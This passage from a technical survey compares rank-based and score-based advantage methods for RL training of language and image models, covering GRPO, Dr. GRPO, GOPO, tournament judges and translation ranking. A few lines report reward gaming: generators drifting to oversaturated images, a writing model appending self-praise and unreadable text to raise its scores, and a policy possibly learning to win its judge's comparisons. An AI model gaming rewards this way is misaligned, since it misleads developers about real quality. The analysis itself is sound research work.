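Optimisation methods that use only the order of scores are older than RLHF, and they work well on problems with no trade-offs between prompts. *Evolution strategies* search for a good solution to a single problem, such as a wing shape with low drag, by sampling candidates, scoring them and moving towards the better ones. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) replaces each score with a weight that depends only on its rank, then uses the natural gradient to update the probability distribution that generates the candidates. With four candidates, the formula gives weights of 0.48, 0.02, −0.25 and −0.25, however much better the best candidate is than the rest. Any increasing transformation of the scores therefore leaves the update unchanged. The paper reports that the exact weights matter little, and that evenly spaced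 ones also work. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) still describes rank-based weights as a common choice.

The covariance argument doesn't fully cover these methods, because their search distribution, often a Gaussian, can't change the probability of each candidate separately. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) puts them in a general framework that replaces scores with quantiles. In that framework, *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) proves that a very small step improves a chosen quantile of the scores, such as the median. A quantile suits rank-based methods better than the mean because it corresponds to the same candidate after any increasing transformation of the scores.

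*Dueling bandits* are problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues) introduced them for cases where people can't easily give scores, such as the taste of food or the quality of search results. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and count which method's results get more clicks. The learner tries to find the best option while losing as little as possible. Its loss in each round is the best option's edge over the two it picked, with edge defined as the probability of winning minus one half.

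Yue and colleagues assume that the options have a true order and that the edge between any two options is at least as large as the edge between any neighbouring pair in the range they span. Under this assumption, win rates follow the true order, which rules out cases like Xing's. If the best option has an edge of ε over the second best, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Their method's total expected loss for K options over T rounds is proportional to (K/ε) log T, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites dueling bandits as a precedent for training language models on ranks alone.

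Without that assumption, learning from comparisons can be much slower than learning from scores. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) lets the probabilities of winning change from round to round, and measures the learner against the option with the highest average win rate. Over T rounds, the best possible method's loss then grows in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with √T when the learner sees scores. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million rounds is 10,000 with comparisons and 1,000 with scores.

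## Group-normalised and rank-based updates

GRPO, a standard method for training language models to reason, removes the level and scale of the rewards before each update. Rank-based methods also remove the spacing between the answers' rewards, leaving only their order. Several experiments favour ranks over scores, but most also changed something else.

### GRPO's advantage, step by step

For a group of G answers to the same prompt, the advantage of answer i is

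A_i = (r_i − mean) / std,

where r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets this advantage, and GRPO then limits the size of the update in the same way as PPO. If all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO sets their advantages to 0.

If four answers have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, subtracting their mean of 0.65 gives −0.55, −0.45, −0.35 and +1.35. This removes the group's overall reward level. Each result is that answer's average reward difference from the group, as Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Range-GRPO*. It equals the RLOO advantage up to a constant factor, so the average update still follows the policy gradient. When Niu, He and colleagues (2026) replaced the group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.5 for right-or-wrong rewards in *From Absolute to Relative*, training became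 less stable and accuracy dropped significantly.

The second step divides by the standard deviation, 0.78, which gives −0.70, −0.57, −0.45 and +1.72. This removes the scale, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 20 would get the same advantages. The division keeps the relative spacing, so the gap between the top two answers is still 17 times each of the other gaps.

After the division, the squares of the advantages average 1 in every group whose rewards differ. No advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four answers, so the best answer above is almost at the limit. If its reward rose from 2 to 20, its advantage would stay at about 1.73, and the other three would get −0.59, −0.58 and −0.57. One extreme score can therefore nearly erase the differences between the other answers' advantages.

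With only two answers in a group, normalisation also removes the spacing between rewards. Each reward is half the gap away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the size of the gap. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, only the sign of the reward difference remains. GRPO with groups of two is therefore purely order-based, even if the rewards come from a calibrated ten-point scale.

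### How near ties become large differences

Rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 get the same advantages as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it makes little difference to these advantages. *HumorGen* (2026), a paper on training models to write jokes, uses a constant of one millionth.

The table compares three ways of computing the advantage. The last column uses evenly spaced ranks from −2 to 2.

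| Reward | Minus the mean | GRPO | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.70 | −2.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.57 | −0.67 |
| 0.3 | −0.35 | −0.45 | +0.67 |
| 2.0 | +1.35 | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| | | | |
| 0.500 | −0.0015 | −1.34 | −2.00 |
| 0.501 | −0.0005 | −0.45 | −0.67 |
| 0.502 | +0.0005 | +0.45 | +0.67 |
| 0.503 | +0.0015 | +1.34 | +2.00 |

Magnifying the score differences in the second group helps if the scores put the answers in the right order. For example, GRPO would have undone the reward shrinkage that slowed training in Razin and colleagues' experiment. But if the four answers are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, GRPO and rank-based methods both still make a full-strength update. These updates average out over many groups, but they add noise.

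In the first group, using ranks also changes the direction of the third answer's update. That answer scores barely more than the second, and GRPO makes both less likely. With ranks, the third answer gets +0.67 because it's in the top half, so it becomes more likely.

Whether GRPO's advantages or ranks work better depends on whether the score of 2.0 reflects the answer's true reward. The gain from a small exponential update is proportional to the correlation between the advantages and the true rewards. For this group, GRPO's advantages and the ranks have a correlation of 0.83. If the four answers are equally likely and their scores are correct, ranks lose 17% of the possible gain for a given spread of advantages. If instead the true rewards are evenly spaced and the reward model inflated the top score, GRPO loses the same 17%.

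### The case against dividing by the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that GRPO should not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division doesn't appear in the gradient of the expected reward. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") only subtracts the group's mean reward. It also drops GRPO's division by the length of each answer, which gave long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones.

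They call the effect of dividing by the standard deviation a *difficulty bias*. When rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is smallest on questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, so dividing by it gives those questions more weight.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how the GRPO and Dr. GRPO updates differ in size. If k of the G answers in a group are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. Both methods move the policy in the same direction, towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones, but GRPO multiplies this direction by σ and Dr. GRPO multiplies it by σ². The table gives these multipliers for groups of eight.

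| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO advantage, right | GRPO advantage, wrong | GRPO multiplier | Dr. GRPO multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Both methods give the most weight to groups split evenly between right and wrong answers. A group with one right answer gets 66% of that weight under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

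This changes what training maximises. Thrampoulidis and colleagues, cited by Bay and Yearick, showed that with large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the policy's success rate on a question. Raising p from 5% to 15% then counts 1.7 times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%. Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p itself, so the two improvements count equally. Using measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raises the share of the gradient coming from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

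A developer might want more weight on hard problems, so calling this weighting a "bias" doesn't show that it is harmful. Dividing by the standard deviation is more clearly harmful when the size of a reward difference reflects how much it matters. In the earlier double-checking example, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation would make the gain of 10 points on one prompt count no more than the loss of 1 point on another. GRPO would therefore make double-checking less common, as training on the order alone does. Subtracting the mean without dividing would correctly make it more common.

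The division can also favour the wrong answer to a single prompt if the reward depends on chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain outcomes, and derives the bias that the division introduces into the advantage. For example, suppose an event occurs 80% of the time, a group consists of two forecasts, 80% and 100%, and the reward is minus the squared error. When the event occurs, the 100% forecast scores 0.04 more. When it doesn't, the 80% forecast scores 0.36 more, which gives it the higher average reward. But after the division, the higher-scoring forecast gets the same advantage whatever the margin, so the updates favour the 100% forecast on average because it scores higher 80% of the time.

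*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds a practical concern, that dividing by a small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Dr. GRPO kept the model's reasoning performance and made its wrong answers much shorter. One would expect shorter wrong answers from dropping the division by length, so this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

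### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as a way to choose the step size for each prompt. A gradient step can safely be longer where the gradient changes more slowly. For a simplified policy with right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that the gradient's rate of change on each prompt is at most a constant times the reward variance, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. Steps can therefore be longer on prompts with low variance, and dividing by the standard deviation makes them longer.

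One proof that GRPO converges faster assumes that gradients are exact and that an update for one prompt doesn't affect the others. Under these assumptions, the guarantee for GRPO is better on average if the standard deviation of the reward, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. Its maximum is 0.5, when the policy gets half of its answers right. In a real training run, gradients for different prompts started out nearly independent but became less so, so the second assumption held only at first.

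Ge and colleagues then tested the division by itself. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with three versions of the update, all of which subtracted the group mean. The first divided by each group's standard deviation, the second divided by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, and the third didn't divide.

For the first 100 iterations, the three versions performed about equally. By iteration 300, the version that divided by each group's standard deviation led the undivided version by about 3 percentage points of training accuracy on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The lead later narrowed but didn't disappear. A 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern on a harder training set, though that comparison used a single run. On a training set that the model had mostly solved already, three runs of each version showed no clear difference.

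Niu and colleagues also trained each of two models once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. The two methods' average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks differed by 0.3 points or less. On two kinds of logic puzzle, GRPO did better, by 0.8 points for the smaller model and 5.3 for the larger one. These results don't separate the effects of the two divisions that Dr. GRPO removes, but they give no sign that GRPO's difficulty bias lowers accuracy on such tasks.

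All of this evidence concerns right-or-wrong rewards. Using a reward model trained on comparisons is another reason to divide by the group's standard deviation. Its score gaps measure how consistently people prefer one response to another, so keeping those gaps wouldn't reliably give more weight to the prompts where the choice of response matters most.

### Using only the ranks

Because of this weakness in the gaps, Choi and colleagues use only the order of the scores in their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO). If ρ is an answer's rank in its group, with 1 for the best, its advantage is

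A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1) / (G − 1).

The best answer always gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. A single extreme score can't affect the other answers' values, however large the group is. The rest of the update is the same as in GRPO.

They compared the two methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, sampling eight answers to each of 128 prompts per step. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, general chat and following instructions, with rewards from existing reward models. For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared answers from the two policies at the same training step. It chose a winner on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the majority determined the overall winner. The researchers randomised the order of the answers.

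The table summarises GOPO's win rates over all the tested training steps and three sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are.

| Model | Summaries, average | Summaries, range | Chat, average | Chat, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 51–62% | 51% | 47–57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 46–60% | 53% | 47–60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 52–61% | 53% | 46–59% |

GOPO usually outperformed GRPO by a small margin. It also reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. On instruction following, where a program checks requirements such as a length limit, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached higher scores earlier with GOPO.

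### Ranks or larger steps?

GOPO also has larger advantages than GRPO. GRPO's squared advantages average 1, while GOPO's average

4(G + 1) / [3(G − 1)],

which is 1.71 for groups of eight. If the eight rewards were already evenly spaced, the two methods would agree completely on the relative sizes of the advantages, but GOPO's would be 1.31 times as large. As *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains, multiplying a group's advantages by some factor multiplies its contribution to GRPO's gradient by the same factor, even with the limits on the size of the update.

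The effect on training depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, each step would be 31% longer at the same learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, cancels most of any constant scaling of the gradient, but larger advantages would still carry more weight relative to the KL penalty. Choi and colleagues found that GOPO's KL divergence from the starting policy rose more steeply, so the two policies had moved different distances by the same training step. They attribute the steeper rise to GOPO's larger gradients.

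Faster movement could explain much of the saving in steps. When GOPO first matched GRPO's best held-out reward, its answers won 50% to 53% of comparisons judged by GPT-5 against those of the final GRPO policy, so GOPO had reached about the same quality in fewer steps. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO's average win rate on summaries fell from 56% over the first four tested steps to 50% over the last three, which suggests GRPO may have been catching up. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no such decline.

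Choi and colleagues didn't run GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31, or GOPO with its advantages divided by 1.31. Either run would show how much of the benefit comes from the ranks. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would also help.

### Ranks as rewards

Niu and colleagues put the ranks in a different place. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards, converts ranks into rewards before computing the advantages. For tasks without a checkable answer, the reward is

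(G − ρ) / (G − 1),

which runs from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best. Standardising these rewards with GRPO's formula gives GOPO's advantages reduced to a mean square of 1, the same as GRPO's. This makes the method a better test of ranks against scores, because the overall size of the advantages is the same.

They tested it by training Qwen3-1.7B to write, with another model grading the results out of 100. The fine-tuned model scored 70.9 before reinforcement learning. Converting reward scores to ranks raised the average grade from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another, so ranks seem to help a little even without larger advantages. Switching to a new reward model that reads several answers together and ranks them directly had a much bigger effect, raising the grade to 81.3.

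For mathematics and logic, Niu and colleagues also wanted to learn from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick calculate that these make up 44% of groups of eight on their mathematics problems. GRPO learns nothing from such groups, and skipping them distorts estimates made from the remaining ones. For example, if a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about 15% of the answers in its mixed groups of eight are right. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this distortion and shows that dividing by the standard deviation changes its scale but doesn't remove it.

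The hybrid version of the method adds a small bonus for rank to the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(G/ρ − 1).

The tanh function keeps the bonus below 0.1, so a wrong answer can never get a higher reward than a right one. But when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and standardising magnifies those differences. If all eight answers are right, the best gets an advantage of +1.12 and the worst gets −1.58. To avoid punishing right answers this heavily, the method keeps their advantage from falling below −0.001. It also keeps the advantage of wrong answers from rising above +0.001.

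The next table gives average accuracy for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers). "Ranks only" uses the reward from 0 to 1.

| Model and task | GRPO | Ranks only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 53.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, logic | 12.5% | 18.8% | 24.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 62.9% | 64.1% | 65.9% |
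| 8 billion parameters, logic | 54.3% | 61.9% | 64.8% |

The ranking method did better in every row, but it also differed from GRPO in using an additional reward model and in ranking shorter right answers above longer ones.

### Random rankings and unanimous groups

Little of the gain may come from judging quality. In an ablation, the researchers kept every right answer above every wrong one but ordered the answers within each class at random. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the ranking model. The random order therefore produced about 70% of the improvement over GRPO without any information about which right answer was better.

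Niu and colleagues credit the rule that right answers outrank wrong ones, but GRPO's right-or-wrong rewards already contain that information. The limits on the advantages may be a better explanation, if the random version kept them. In a group of eight right answers, a random order would then push some up and barely push any down, and in a group of eight wrong answers it would do the opposite. The method would therefore be using whether a unanimous group was right or wrong, which GRPO discards.

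The results for different group sizes partly fit this explanation. Larger groups are less often unanimous, and the method's advantage over GRPO on eight mathematics benchmarks fell from 1.0 point with groups of eight to zero with groups of 16. But with groups of four, which are unanimous most often, the advantage was only 0.4 points.

### When ranks do worse

*HumorGen* reports a case where ranks did much worse than scores. Its developers had six comic personas produce 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, and a language model compared every pair to give each joke an Elo rating. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate all the jokes, giving more weight to those with higher advantages. On jokes about 50 new headlines, the model trained with advantages from standardised ratings scored 1,093 on a Bradley–Terry scale, and the one trained with advantages from evenly spaced ranks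 scored 955.

The developers conclude that ranks discarded useful information about how much better the best jokes were. This is plausible because a few jokes were rated far above the rest. But the ranks also ran only from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.60, compared with 1 for the standardised ratings. Since the weight on a joke grew exponentially with its advantage, this narrower range gave the worst jokes more weight relative to the best. When the developers trained the model to reason before writing, the two methods scored almost the same, 957 and 950. None of these versions improved on the original model, which had scored 1,145.

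### Weighting uncertain differences

*Range-GRPO* offers an alternative to trusting every gap between scores or discarding them all. It estimates a range for each answer's reward, based on how far a language-model judge's scores were from the truth on a small set of labelled examples. It then averages the differences between the midpoints of the ranges, but multiplies each difference by

λ / (h_i + h_j + λ),

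where h_i and h_j are half the widths of the two ranges and λ is a constant. If both ranges shrink to single points, the method is the same as subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

In an example from the paper, three answers have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and the first has by far the widest range. Subtracting the mean gives the second answer an advantage of −0.007, but it should be positive because that answer has the highest true reward. Giving less weight to comparisons with the uncertain first answer raises the advantage to +0.003. On reasoning benchmarks, the method's average accuracy was 5.2% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method that also learned from both labelled and unlabelled prompts. On benchmarks unlike the training data, it was 7.0% higher.

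## Computing rewards from head-to-head judgements

A judge that only picks the better of two answers doesn't directly supply what GRPO needs, which is a number for every answer in the group. The obvious conversion is to compare every answer with every other and use its win rate as the reward:

win rate = (number of answers it beats) / (G − 1).

In a group of four answers, a consistent judge produces win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These are the rank-based rewards that Niu and colleagues used, so they preserve the order of the answers but not the size of the quality gaps between them. Repeated verdicts from an inconsistent judge could recover some of that information, but training usually uses only one verdict per pair.

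*Think-RM* (2025) preserves more information about how far apart answers are in quality by using a judge that also grades the strength of each preference. The method enters these strengths in a table of answer pairs and computes the advantages from it. If the judge only picks a winner, the method divides the verdict by the length of the judge's written reasoning, on the assumption that the judge writes more when the answers are close in quality.

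The number of judgements needed to compare all pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. Eight answers make 28 pairs, 16 make 120 and 100 make 4,950, and judging each pair in both orders to offset position bias doubles the number of judgements. The judge is often a language model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so every comparison takes substantial computation.

### Cheaper ways to compare a group

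One way to reduce the number of comparisons is to pick one answer as a reference and compare the others with it. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang et al., 2025) chooses the reference at random from the group. An answer gets an advantage of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise. If the reference is the third best of eight, the top two answers get +1 and the rest get −1, so the fourth best gets the same advantage as the worst. Averaged over all possible references, an answer's advantage rises linearly with its win rate, so the method gives a noisy estimate of the all-pairs reward.

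A very good or very bad reference gives almost every answer the same advantage. Jia and colleagues drop the prompt when this happens, which they define for a group of 16 as 13 or more answers having the same sign. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, 7 of the 16 possible references would trigger this rule. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a finer-grained version, in which the judge sees each answer beside the reference in both orders and scores the answer.

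The reference can also come from outside the group. The share of answers that beat it then gives some information about how good the group is. But GRPO subtracts that share along with the rest of the group's average, and once every answer beats the reference, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Jia and colleagues considered reusing a strong answer from an earlier training step, but found that the policy soon surpassed it.

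*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA language model, arranges the answers in a circle and compares each one with the next. Each answer is in only two comparisons, so its result depends heavily on its neighbours. The fourth best of eight answers could win both or lose both. The judge also scores each answer from 1 to 5, which reduces this problem.

In a knockout tournament, the winners of each round are compared with each other until one answer is left. This takes only n − 1 comparisons for n answers, but the two best answers may meet in the first round, and the loser then ranks no higher than the other first-round losers. *GenSelect* (2025) notes that knockout tournaments save computation but add delay, since each round has to wait for the one before. A *Swiss-system* tournament, used in many chess events, eliminates no answers and keeps pairing those that have the same record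 so far.

Finally, a judge can read the whole group and rank it in one pass. This takes one call, but the judge has more to read and keep track of. The table gives the number of comparisons for each method, assuming each pair is judged in only one order.

| Method | Comparisons for n answers | 8 answers | 16 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 4,950 |
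| Swiss system | n/2 per round, about log₂ n rounds | 12 | 32 | 350 |
| Knockout with seeding | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 30 | 198 |
| Circle | n | 8 | 16 | 100 |
| One reference from the group | n − 1 | 7 | 15 | 99 |
| Whole group at once | One call | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Win rates for generated images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on win rates to address a failure of ordinary scoring. When they trained it with GRPO on scores from the reward model HPSv2, the scores kept rising, but the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

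Wang and colleagues describe a problem they call *illusory advantage*. Images sampled for the same prompt look alike and get nearly equal scores, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies the small gaps. The policy then learns to produce whatever caused the gaps, including features that the reward model wrongly favours. They argue that win rates avoid this because they spread the rewards between 0 and 1.

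The diagnosis is plausible, but the wider spread can't be what fixes the problem, because Pref-GRPO standardises the win rates within each group too. Equally good images therefore still produce a full-strength update if the judge picks a winner in every pair. Win rates could instead help because they stop one extreme score from dominating its group, and because a judge may order two similar images more accurately when it sees them side by side.

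The researchers tested the trained generators on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image against one to five specific requirements. GenEval is an older test made by other researchers.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
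| Win rates from a comparative judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The comparative judge beat the best score-based reward by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, with the largest gains on text rendering and logical reasoning. In the fourth row, UnifiedReward is still the judge, but its scores are converted into win rates. This change gained only 0.70 points on UniGenBench, or 12% of the lead, and accounted for 26% of the lead on GenEval. It also removed much of the drift towards dark images, so ignoring how far apart the scores are seems to make training more stable even when it adds little to the test results.

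Most of the improvement came with the comparative judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which is a different model and reasons before it chooses. Wang and colleagues didn't train a generator on that model's scores for single images, so their experiment can't separate the effect of comparing from the effects of reasoning or of having a better judge. But UniGenBench checks single images against stated requirements, so a generator couldn't do well merely because the test resembled its training signal.

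Reversing 10% of the judge's verdicts at random during training lowered the UniGenBench score to 67.92 but preserved 81% of the original gain. The extra comparisons added a manageable delay. With groups of eight, computing rewards by comparison took 112 judgements and 7 seconds per training step, compared with 32 judgements and 3 seconds for scoring. With groups of 16, it took 480 judgements and 22 seconds, compared with 64 judgements and 5 seconds. The delay grew more slowly than the number of pairs because the judge ran on separate processors that handled many comparisons at once.

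### Tournaments for agents

Comparing all pairs takes more computation when each answer is a long record of an agent's work. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips using maps, timetables and other tools, and to write research reports from web searches. They call the full record of reasoning, tool calls and final answer a *trajectory*.

To check how reliably a language model judge scores such work, they first had it score the same trajectories for an example prompt many times. Repeated scores for one trajectory varied about as much as scores across the group. Since the variation across the group includes this noise, little of it can have come from real differences in quality, and GRPO would have magnified mostly noise.

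ArenaRL replaces the scores with ranks from a tournament. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes one trajectory by always choosing its most likely next token, and samples the rest of the group at random.
2. The judge compares each sampled trajectory with the first one, and the resulting scores determine the seeding.
3. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on through a knockout. This keeps the likely best trajectories apart until late in the tournament.
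4. Trajectories rank by how many rounds they survive, with average scores breaking ties. GRPO's formula then standardises the ranks.

Zhang and colleagues compared this design with four others on Open-Travel, their test of 250 travel requests. Two language models, Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet, judged each result against one from a strong commercial model. The table gives the average win rate for training with groups of eight.

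| Ranking method | Comparisons per group | Win rate on Open-Travel |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Comparison with one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random pairings | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded tournament performed nearly as well as comparing all pairs, with half as many comparisons. With 250 requests, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the top few methods, but each almost certainly improved on the starting model.

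Larger groups helped much more than a better tournament. ArenaRL's win rate rose from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. GRPO, using the same judge to score answers one at a time, reached only 16.4%, no better than the model before reinforcement learning. On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and GRPO 25.2%, counting only valid answers. ArenaRL produced a valid answer 99% of the time and GRPO 17%. GRPO often failed because its text grew longer than the model could handle.

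### What the tournament judge could see

In these experiments, GRPO's judge read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge and the test judges also read the reasoning and tool calls. Some of ArenaRL's lead could therefore come from training with a judge that read the same kinds of evidence as the test judges.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, helps to measure this effect. It trained the same base model with two methods whose judge compared only final answers. Both papers report identical figures for GRPO and for the model before reinforcement learning, so the results should be comparable.

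| Method | What the judge reads | Win rate on Open-Travel |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, separate scores | Answer | 16.4% |
| Writing-Zero, random reference | Answer | 25.8% |
| Pref-GRPO, all pairs | Answer | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL, seeded tournament | Whole trajectory | 41.8% |

Comparing all pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately raised the win rate by 15.8 points, with the same judge and the same information about each answer. That gain is 62% of ArenaRL's lead over GRPO, so most of the lead doesn't depend on the judge seeing the whole trajectory. This is stronger evidence for pairwise comparison than the image experiment, which also changed the judge.

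The test still favours comparative training because it measures win rates, and Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two test judges. A policy that had learned to win Qwen3-Max's comparisons would score well even if its plans were no better. Human verdicts agreed with the test judges' verdicts 73.9% of the time, which is reassuring but does not rule out this effect. *RRC* (2026) has the same problem, since it trains on rankings from a pairwise judge and reports head-to-head win rates decided by another language model.

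Two results suggest that ArenaRL's gains are more than an artefact of the test. On three writing benchmarks, where a language model scores each text, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6. ArenaFlow, a later method from the same researchers, won 56.8% of comparisons on Open-Travel when trained with GPT-5 as the judge, slightly more than the 55.4% it won when trained with Qwen3-Max, even though GPT-5 wasn't one of the test judges.

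In ArenaFlow, the judge also identifies the steps that decided each comparison. In a winning trajectory, these steps get up to twice the advantage of the other steps. The judge also records reusable strategies, and the most useful ones are added to the policy's instructions for later tasks. The win rate fell from 55.4% to 48.6% without the extra advantage for decisive steps, and to 41.2% without the stored strategies. ArenaRL reached 35.9% in this comparison, lower than its earlier 41.8% because both methods skipped the initial fine-tuning on examples.

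Zhang and colleagues also counted the judgements needed for eight groups of 16 trajectories. GRPO needed 128, ArenaRL 240 and ArenaFlow 248, while comparing all pairs needed 960. Training took about a third longer with ArenaRL than with GRPO, and about twice as long with all-pairs comparison.

### Creative writing

Jia and colleagues tested their random-reference method on Chinese creative writing, which has no checkable answers. Their comparative judge writes down principles for the task, criticises both texts and then scores each from 0 to 10. They used this judge to train Writing-Zero from a 32-billion-parameter base model. For comparison, they trained the same base model using GRPO and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

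On the company's own writing test, Writing-Zero scored 3.84 and the model trained with Bradley–Terry rewards scored 2.83. On WritingBench, a public test, Writing-Zero scored 8.29 and the Bradley–Terry model scored 8.87. The researchers discount the 8.87 because that model's answers had become largely unreadable, which suggests that WritingBench can give high scores to nonsense. The Bradley–Terry rewards also encouraged the model to append passages praising its own work, which were about seven times as long as Writing-Zero's.

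The difference was much smaller when training began from a model that had already learned to write from examples. The comparative method scored 3.93 on the company's test, and the Bradley–Terry method scored 3.69. People comparing the two models preferred the comparative one in 28 cases, the Bradley–Terry one in 18, and neither in 120. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

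The comparative judge did this despite being less accurate. It picked the preferred text in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the Bradley–Terry model, which was trained on far more data. Razin and colleagues' results show how a policy can still learn faster from a less accurate reward model. A judge's accuracy on existing texts is also weak evidence of its accuracy on texts that a policy learns to write during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own reference judge, whose 79% agreement with readers' votes was measured only on existing stories.

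Jia and colleagues changed the judge, the advantage formula and the selection of prompts together. They didn't train with the comparative judge under GRPO, or with the Bradley–Terry scores under their own formula, so it's unclear which change or changes caused the improvement.

### Ranking translations together

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, had the judge rank a whole group of translations at once. They first tested this on a judge with no special training. Across six sets of translations, mostly rated by people, Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56.2% of pairs correctly when it scored translations separately and 70.1% when it read the group together. The gap was widest on sentences full of idioms and slang, where accuracy rose from 51.3% to 88.9%. Part of the difference comes from ties, which count as errors unless the translations are equally good. Separate scoring often produced ties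 by giving several translations full marks.

They then trained 7-billion-parameter judges on Chinese and English. A judge that ranked groups of translations reached 64.4% accuracy, and one that scored translations separately reached 48.6%. But the second judge had also learned from worse labels, because Gemini had produced them by scoring one translation at a time. A Bradley–Terry model, which scores translations separately but learned from preferences, reached 62.1%. On average, learning from good comparisons mattered more than seeing the group when judging, although the group judge was still clearly more accurate on the idioms and slang.

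The differences were much larger when the researchers used the judges to train a multilingual translation policy. The next table gives scores from another language model, which had a human translation for reference. BLEURT is an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation.

| Training reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
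| None | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Judge scoring separately | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
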